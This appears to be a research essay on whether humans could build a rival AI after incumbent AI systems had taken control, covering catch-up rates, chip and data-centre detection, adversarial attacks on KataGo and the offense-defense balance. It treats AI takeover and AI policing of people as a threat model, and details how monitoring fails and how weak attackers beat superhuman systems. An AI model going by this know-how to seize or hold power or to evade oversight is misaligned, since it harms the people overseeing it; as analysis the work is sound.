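The range is so wide because few models define each line. One line falls about twofold a year and another nearly 30,000-fold. The first model to reach a level may also have used more computation than it needed. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Sixteen days later, the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B that scored 145.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4. Alibaba had used about a hundredth as much computation, a difference too large to explain by sixteen days of progress in training efficiency.

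Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of this problem. A MIRI report found that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models outperformed a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, despite using about a tenth of the training computation. That is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in training computation per year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers, so it needs less computation for training partly because it uses more when answering.

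In a February 2026 survey of the evidence, Epoch AI found estimates of annual software progress ranging from 1.1x to 300x and distrusted all of them. Its own best guess was 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because it attributes much of the gain to better training data.

The number of years a fall of a given size takes is the logarithm of the fall divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate. At 3 times a year, a thousandfold fall takes log 1,000 / log 3, or 6.3 years.

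| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Time for a thousandfold fall | Time for a millionfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of both 80% ranges | 10 years | 20 years |
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 years | 6 years |
| 20 times | Expectation of MIRI's author | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 60 times | Weighted average, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

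If the computing power that followers need to reach a given level fell 20-fold each year, a newcomer with a thousandth of the computing power that the incumbents used could reach their level 2.3 years after they did. This assumes that the newcomer receives the improvements that followers receive today.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a reasonable stand-in for followers' models, because most of their developers have much less computing power than the leading companies. Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the earliest leading model that did equally well.

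On December 3, 2026, machine-learning researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Government testers have reported similar lags. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists other measurements.

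| Date | Measured by | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open models, all abilities | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all abilities | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models, all abilities | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all abilities | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
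| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

These numbers don't show a steady trend, partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

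How well Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, compares with its rivals depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the latest leading models.

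A small difference in scores can also correspond to a long lag. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) describes a Stanford report in which the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

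Most of these measurements give the age of the leading model that a follower now matches, not how long the follower will need to reach the current frontier. In May, open models were four months behind by the first measure, but they were 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that pace a follower would need about seven months to cover 8 points. The first measure underestimates the time needed when the leaders have just made a large jump. AISI warned in July that open models' progress at hacking didn't show whether they could repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

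Published lags also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, like the internal Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm.

### Late entrants that caught up, and some that fell back

The largest AI companies can lose their leads within weeks. On Epoch AI's index, Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later. Google retook the lead in February, and OpenAI regained it two weeks later. The differences were smaller than the margins of error, but neither company had a lasting advantage.

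xAI joined this group from a late start. The company was founded in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3. xAI got there mainly by using a great deal of hardware. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month, with perhaps an eighth of the training computation. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and another OpenAI model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

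DeepSeek came close to the lead in January 2025, when it released R1 a few months after OpenAI's o1. R1 took about a tenth of the training computation, if Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was then at its smallest. DeepSeek didn't stay that close. In December 2025 its V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index, and ten days later GPT-5.2 scored 153.7. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's next version, V4 Pro, was eight months behind the leading models.

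Meta has much more money, but its record is similar. In April 2026, its Muse Spark scored 155.1, within three points of the best model then available. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12. The following month, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, which uses a different scale, and gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65. Those results don't include a second version, Muse Wonder Full.

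Amazon released Ergo on December 1. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro shows how soon a small gap can reopen when rivals release better models. In late October, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that the model would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on the Intelligence Index. By early December, EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, and Fable 5.2's score implies a gap of at least 18.

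SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds the same pattern in earlier years. Mixtral, an open model from December 2023, seemed to be closing in on GPT-4 until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

A company can enter this competition with almost no experience of building large models. Willison (2025) quotes an assessment that some Chinese companies began building them only after DeepSeek's success and took about six months to come near the best open models. But they were catching up with models that anyone could download and study.

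### What makes catching up cheap

The main ways to catch up are to copy published ideas, train on a rival's outputs, hire its staff and buy the same chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these methods could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. It judges each method by whether it helps the company with less computing power more than it helps the rival.

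Published ideas spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Sometimes proof that something is possible is enough to make others try. But the leaders read their rivals' papers too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in that time.

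Staff who change jobs also carry knowledge to and from the leading developers. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but the richest companies can usually pay more. Junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, favours the follower much more clearly. The follower asks the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's ability with 3% of its training computation. Training on four billion tokens, or roughly three billion words, was enough to give smaller models much of R1's reasoning ability. MiniMax, another Chinese company, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

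Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while its students scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Gains on one test can also exaggerate the overall improvement. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower several times as efficient across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it.

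In 2026 American companies made distillation harder, which provides a rough test of how much their Chinese rivals depend on it. 佘 describes more than two months in which no Chinese company released a major new flagship model, and many observers concluded that Chinese progress had relied on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro despite the stronger defences. It attributes the improvement in K3 to its own design changes. The episode shows that distillation wasn't the only source of progress, but the period was too short to show how much progress would slow without it. Moonshot could also have collected useful data before the restrictions.

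Chips are the most obvious thing a developer can buy. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) combined. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies may buy, though some still get restricted chips through smuggling or rent them through cloud services. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that export controls and the campaign against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. EconoTimes reports that limits on computing power could lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

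### Leaders that share nothing and sell nothing

Incumbents could block most of these routes. They wouldn't need to publish research or employ people who might leave, and they could keep the best chips for themselves. A newcomer would still have everything humans had published before the incumbents took over, including open-weight models, since developers can't recall copies that others have downloaded. It would also know that superintelligence is possible, which no company knows today.

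The higher estimates of catch-up progress would then be poor guides. MIRI's estimate includes gains from distillation because today's followers can use it. Even the estimate of threefold progress a year comes from a worldwide field that published much of its work and had more chips every year. A secret project with little hardware and no access to the leaders' discoveries would probably progress more slowly. It would therefore need more than six years to make up for a thousandfold disadvantage, and the incumbents would have advanced further by then.

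If the incumbents sold their services to people, distillation would remain possible. Human customers could easily collect a few billion words of answers during ordinary business, and the incumbents might struggle to tell which customers were building an AI. But the newcomer would need a model large enough to learn from those answers. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad abilities. A project with a thousandth of the incumbents' hardware might only manage to build a weaker copy, or one that was good at just a few things.

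Today's companies also show that matching the leaders' earlier models is much easier than taking the lead. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, using less computing power, but no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since at least 2023. The companies that overtake one another can all afford enormous training runs. xAI was able to make up for a late start by buying hardware, which a human project probably couldn't do if the incumbent AIs controlled the supply.

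A delay of 2.3 years, the catch-up time at 20 times a year, would be a large handicap even at today's pace. In that time, the frontier would advance by about 32 points on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (129) and GPT-5.5 (158).

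## Could humans build a rival without being noticed?

A new AI that needs years to catch up has to get through those years without the incumbents stopping it. While it is weak, they can end the project by cutting the power to its building or seizing its chips. Once it has spread to computers worldwide, stopping it could be very difficult. Surprise therefore helps a weak project only if the project goes from harmless to dangerous before anyone reacts.

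The warning window is the time between the first detectable sign of a project and the point after which nobody can easily stop it. Suppose a group buys chips in January and starts training in June, and by December its AI has copied itself onto machines in many countries. The window is eleven months. If the incumbents miss the chip purchase and notice only the electricity used for training, they have six months to work out what it is for and act.

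### What makes the window longer or shorter

If a rival improved itself quickly, there would be less time to stop it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–Chinese agreement on AI, warns that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could put a superintelligence in charge of the world within a year or two, and that even a competent government would struggle to respond in time. Incumbent AIs would probably cope better because they would think much faster than a government, but they would still need time to reach the right building. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that most of the data-centre construction would happen before the explosion, but that a site running powerful secret AI looks much like one serving ordinary customers.

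The less hardware a project needs, the later others would notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of AI chips into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, so there are many more places to check, and they have fewer workers who might reveal the project. If a brain-like AI needed only one graphics card, as Byrnes guesses, there would be almost nothing to see.

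Splitting a large project across many small sites is not yet a good substitute for building it in one place. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialised AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many to use in secret.

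The need to buy chips gives incumbent AI systems more time to notice a rival project, because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Incumbents that controlled these companies could keep new chips away from people. They would then only have to find the chips people already had, which a project could not easily replace.

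Governments have found it hard to keep track of chips even with this advantage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling can still leave traces in trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports.

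A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that China, with a year's preparation before an agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group's members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain. In *Introducing Plan A*, a country that hides 1.5% of its computing power needs more than a decade to turn it into a decisive strategic advantage. That leaves others a long time to find the hidden computing power, but the calculation no longer holds once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

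### How visible large AI sites are in 2026

Nobody could hide a data centre as large as those leading companies now use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures are estimates of the power available to the computing equipment, and about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

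Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers recognise an AI data centre from above. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that rows of fans usually cover the roof or surround the building. There are also rows of backup generators beside it and an electrical substation nearby. Local permits for the diesel generators often reveal the owner and the planned size. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It works mostly from public sources, so AI systems already in place that could read every electricity meter and company account would presumably find much more.

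Construction also gives a long warning. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

Smaller sites leave much less evidence. Epoch AI finds those below 100 megawatts harder to locate, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling but can hold tens of thousands of chips. A project with a thousandth of New Carlisle's power would use about one megawatt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so one megawatt could run about 800.

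Sales records can help find what satellites miss, but they are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Even a small fraction of these would be enough for many 800-chip projects.

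People who know about a project may give it away. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), international inspectors learned of undeclared nuclear sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. Some members of a human project might talk, and an incumbent AI could offer them a great deal to do so.

### The American estimate of July 1949

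Observers can also know about a project for years and misjudge how close it is to success. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project*, an estimate by six American departments and agencies dated 1 July 1949, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to President Truman, had given the same dates a year earlier. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, eight weeks after the second estimate and almost four years before the most probable date.

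The committee believed its evidence had improved. In a covering note, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that this was its first estimate based on "positive reliable intelligence" instead of educated guesses. The agencies had proof of a large programme to produce heavy water, which some reactors need, and signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. They calculated that reactors using only heavy water could not make enough fuel for a bomb before mid-1951. The new evidence showed that the programme was serious, but the committee did not bring its most probable date forward.

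Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the error to assumptions made several years earlier. American analysts based their timetable on their own country's project. In June 1947 they concluded that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. They assumed that the Soviets would progress from there at the American pace, which made January 1950 the earliest date for a bomb. But the Soviets had help from captured German scientists, published American research and spies. They also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. The CIA's analysts believed that espionage had not helped the Soviets at all, but Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, writes that it saved them a year or two.

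The analysts also thought a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviets. They relied on prewar geological surveys and did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Yet they had strong indirect evidence that the surveys were wrong. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium of this purity could separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody knew of another use for so much of it. Shipping documents and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's report.

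The calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their June 1947 report, the analysts acknowledged that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they trusted the surveys over this evidence and concluded that Soviet uranium reserves could not support them. Steury suggests that scientifically trained analysts may have been uncomfortable with reports from spies. Their office also gave the subject little attention, devoting none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 to it.

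The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, only because it had begun to sample the air for radioactive dust. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected some on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. On 20 September, the CIA's analysts again wrote that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. Truman announced the test three days later. The agency's director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was true of the earliest date the analysts had thought possible but not of the date they had thought most probable.

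The Americans had known about the programme since at least 1946, so hiding its existence had little to do with the failure. They thought they had years left. Incumbents could make a similar mistake if they assumed that a newcomer had to develop the way they did. They might watch for thousands of chips because their own development had needed them, just as the Americans watched for rich uranium ore.

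### How many projects would slip through?

Even AI systems that are very good at detecting rival projects could miss one if humans start enough of them. Suppose humans start 1,000 projects, each of which needs three years to become dangerous, and the existing systems have a 90% chance each year of detecting each project still running. Each project then has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 chance, or one in 1,000, of going undetected for all three years. On average, one of the 1,000 projects would become dangerous before being detected, and the chance that at least one would is about 63%.

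If the yearly chance of detection is 99%, each project's chance of escaping detection for three years falls to one in a million. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 projects escapes is then about one in a thousand. Missing 1% of projects each year instead of 10% makes each project a thousand times less likely to escape, because the tenfold improvement applies in each of the three years.

| Yearly chance of detection | Expected escapes, one-year projects | Three-year projects | Ten-year projects |
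|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 750 | 422 | 56 |
| 50% | 500 | 125 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 1 | almost none |
| 99% | 10 | 0.001 | almost none |

A project's chance of going unnoticed depends as much on how long it takes as on how skilled the observers are. If observers find 90% of the remaining projects each year, about one in 1,000 three-year projects escapes detection. About the same share of ten-year projects escapes observers who find only half each year. But if self-improvement cuts the time needed from three years to one, 100 in 1,000 projects escape even the observers with the 90% rate.

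The 90% figure is an assumption, and human authorities may do much worse. For its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI assumed that reports and investigations had uncovered about 25% of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. The 25% is a share of all smuggling, not a yearly rate, and many smuggled chips probably went to businesses that had no need to hide their existence. Incumbents would also have better tools than customs officers and journalists.

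In the arithmetic, each year is an independent chance to find a project. That is optimistic for the incumbents, because a project that was well hidden last year is probably still well hidden. Suppose the incumbents find 900 of the 1,000 projects in the first year and can never find the other 100. Their detection rate in that year is still 90%, but 100 projects escape instead of one.

The calculation also assumes that the projects are independent. If they all used the same hiding place, the incumbents might find all of them or none. The average number of escapes would stay at one, but the chance of any escape could fall from 63% to as little as 0.1%. At that extreme, if one project escaped, all 1,000 would.

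In other respects the example overstates the newcomers' chances. It counts every undetected project as a success, when most would probably fail for technical reasons. If only one project in a hundred could produce a dangerous AI, the expected number of successes at 90% detection would fall from one to 0.01. A thousand separate attempts may also be too high an estimate, especially if the incumbents' first few discoveries frightened others into giving up. However, the example understates the newcomers' chances by assuming that the incumbents stop every project they detect in time.

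### Would superintelligent observers repeat human mistakes?

One reason to think humans would be noticed is that the Americans already had much of the evidence they needed in 1949. A superintelligent observer could read every shipping document, connect the calcium with the uranium, and ask what the Soviets would have to be doing if the surveys were wrong. It could have thousands of copies study the same evidence from different assumptions, and it would not neglect a subject because it was busy with Berlin. It could also watch people far more closely. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI-run institution could assign an AI to every person.

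But greater intelligence doesn't help if there is no evidence to find. A few hundred old chips in a building with an ordinary electricity bill may leave no clue like the calcium. Newcomers could also use AI to create false trails. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. However intelligent the incumbents were, they could also share a wrong belief about which designs are possible, and would then look in the wrong places.

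Incumbent AIs would probably avoid the mistake of 1949, when observers explained away good evidence about the Soviet bomb. They are more likely to miss a small project that uses an unfamiliar design and leaves few traces. They could rely less on correct estimates by stopping every project at the first sign of it, however far it seemed from success. This would protect them from an error like the one in 1949, but it would also mean acting against many harmless projects, and policing people that closely has its own drawbacks.

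## Could a newcomer do serious harm while still far behind?

A human-built AI that escaped detection would probably still be much weaker than the incumbents. Even if it never caught up, it could damage them or tip the balance between two rival incumbents. The danger depends partly on whether great ability protects a system from much weaker opponents. Researchers have tested this most clearly in the board game Go.

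### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games, even though their program loses to human amateurs.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, which made it better at Go in general. Wang and colleagues instead had their attacker play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves, so it learned whatever worked against that one opponent. When looking ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Because a beginner loses every game to KataGo, the attacker started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

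The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, an older AI chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. With one extra rule about when it could pass, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the attacker.

Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using 2,223 chip-days, about 14% of the total used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

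People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used similar attacks against several other leading programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

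### Repairs that did not last

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a patched version that searched only a little. After another 1,155 chip-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 steps of search per move.

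Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo that had practised on known attacks, put another version through nine rounds of attack and repair, and built a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's type of network. New attackers beat all three. The table includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI.

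| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 steps of search, but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with differences a human would find minor.

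Incumbents that learned in similar ways could share a weakness even if their designs differed. KataGo's developer had suspected that its type of network judges groups of stones by local patterns, which fail on large rings. But the transformer program had the same weakness, as did programs from several other teams. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program's opponent shares its misunderstandings and so seldom exposes them.

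Researchers still treat these attacks as a problem. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions them as an example of how superhuman programs fall short. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which an AI fails and does not need to train an attacker first. Searches that need less computation could help defenders as much as attackers. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

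### How much of this carries over to incumbents

Wang and colleagues could play against an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked, but a newcomer would rarely have a copy of an incumbent to practise on. If it could only send questions to an incumbent that sold its services, the incumbent might notice the pattern and cut it off. The newcomer could practise on a similar system instead, but this is less effective. The ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against. If one success were enough and the defender never reacted, a 6.1% chance per attempt would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts.

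But an incumbent would react. KataGo plays the same way after a defeat, but a person who lost to the ring trick could learn to avoid it, and a superintelligence should learn faster than a person. Tseng and colleagues also found that it is easy to defend against any one fixed attack. They suggest using defences that KataGo didn't have, which change while an attacker is still learning. A newcomer could therefore expect each weakness to work about once, so it would have to do lasting damage on that attempt.

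Learning under attack can go wrong, however. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied small games in which an attacker removes some of its opponent's possible moves. In a simple form of poker, a normally trained player lost 0.58 on the paper's scale because of the attack. Players that trained under attack ended with losses of about 2.7. Few attackers could remove a superintelligence's options this way, so the result is only a warning that a system may not adapt well to an attack by training under it.

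The Go attackers also had a lot of computing power by a newcomer's standards. A thousandth of KataGo's training computation would be about 16 chip-days, less than Wang and colleagues used for their first attack, which was stopped by a single rule. The later attacks took between 5% and 26% of the defender's total. But once somebody finds a weakness, exploiting it can take almost no computation, as the human players showed. A newcomer that discovered a weakness by luck or insight, or learned of one from someone else, could skip the computation-heavy search.

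Defending is in some ways easier in Go, because the attacker can only place a stone or pass. An incumbent that owns factories, power stations and networks must guard against many more kinds of attack. But it could lose a data centre and carry on, whereas KataGo loses the whole game when it loses the ring of stones.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

How much an incumbent could lose at once depends on what technology makes possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but some among billions would, and hundreds of cities might be destroyed. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it gets far better at policing individuals or cooperating globally.

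According to Bostrom, the danger arises if it is extremely easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm. Suppose five fairly skilled people can make a weapon in a year. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a germ that can kill billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The two weapons are equally hard to make, but the world would have to stop every group from making the germ.

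This applies to incumbents only if something equally easy to make could destroy what they depend on. A germ can't infect a data centre, although it could hurt incumbents that still needed human workers. For the incumbents themselves, the equivalent of a germ might be a flaw in software that they all run. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also allows that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even when technology is almost fully developed, in which case no lead would make the incumbents safe.

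Robin Hanson's reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or hacking. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears that attackers will gain an overwhelming advantage to failed predictions of collapse from oil shortages. These objections concern human history, and a newcomer AI would be a new kind of small group, but they are still a good reason not to assume that attack always gets easier.

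In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and software attacks (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019), more spending by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, and the attacker needs one that the defender hasn't found and repaired. If each side independently finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker finds 10 on average, of which the defender has missed 9.

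| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 99% | about 1 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.1 |

The last row resembles a weak newcomer facing a strong incumbent, and the defender is fairly safe in that case. But the calculation assumes that the two sides search for flaws independently. A newcomer that is good at finding exactly the flaws the incumbent overlooks could have all ten to exploit.

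Incumbents could also arrange to survive an attack they failed to prevent. Bostrom describes how the nuclear powers did this in the Cold War by putting missiles in submarines, in hardened silos and, in the Soviet case, on trucks, so that no first strike could destroy them all. An AI can go further because it can copy itself to many sites. If an attack had a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 sites, independently of the others, it would destroy all of them about once in 38,000 attacks.

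Copies protect much better against bombs than against a shared flaw. The ring trick works against every copy of KataGo, so adding copies doesn't make it safer. An incumbent would need backups that differ from one another, some of them disconnected from any network. It would also need to judge correctly which backups an attacker couldn't reach. Both superpowers trusted their submarines to stay hidden, yet Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said American forces could at one time track each Soviet submarine individually.

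### A trusted defence with a hidden flaw

A recent example comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Much of it relies on problems that experts believe are too hard to solve in practice. They believe this largely because many people have tried and failed.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, according to the statement, "have always existed". The companies had told the US government about them and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents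 no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is close.

Defenders had relied on this mathematics for years without knowing about the flaws. A superintelligent incumbent might also rely on something it had tested many times and still misjudged. Newer defences can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, although the attack affected no system in use.

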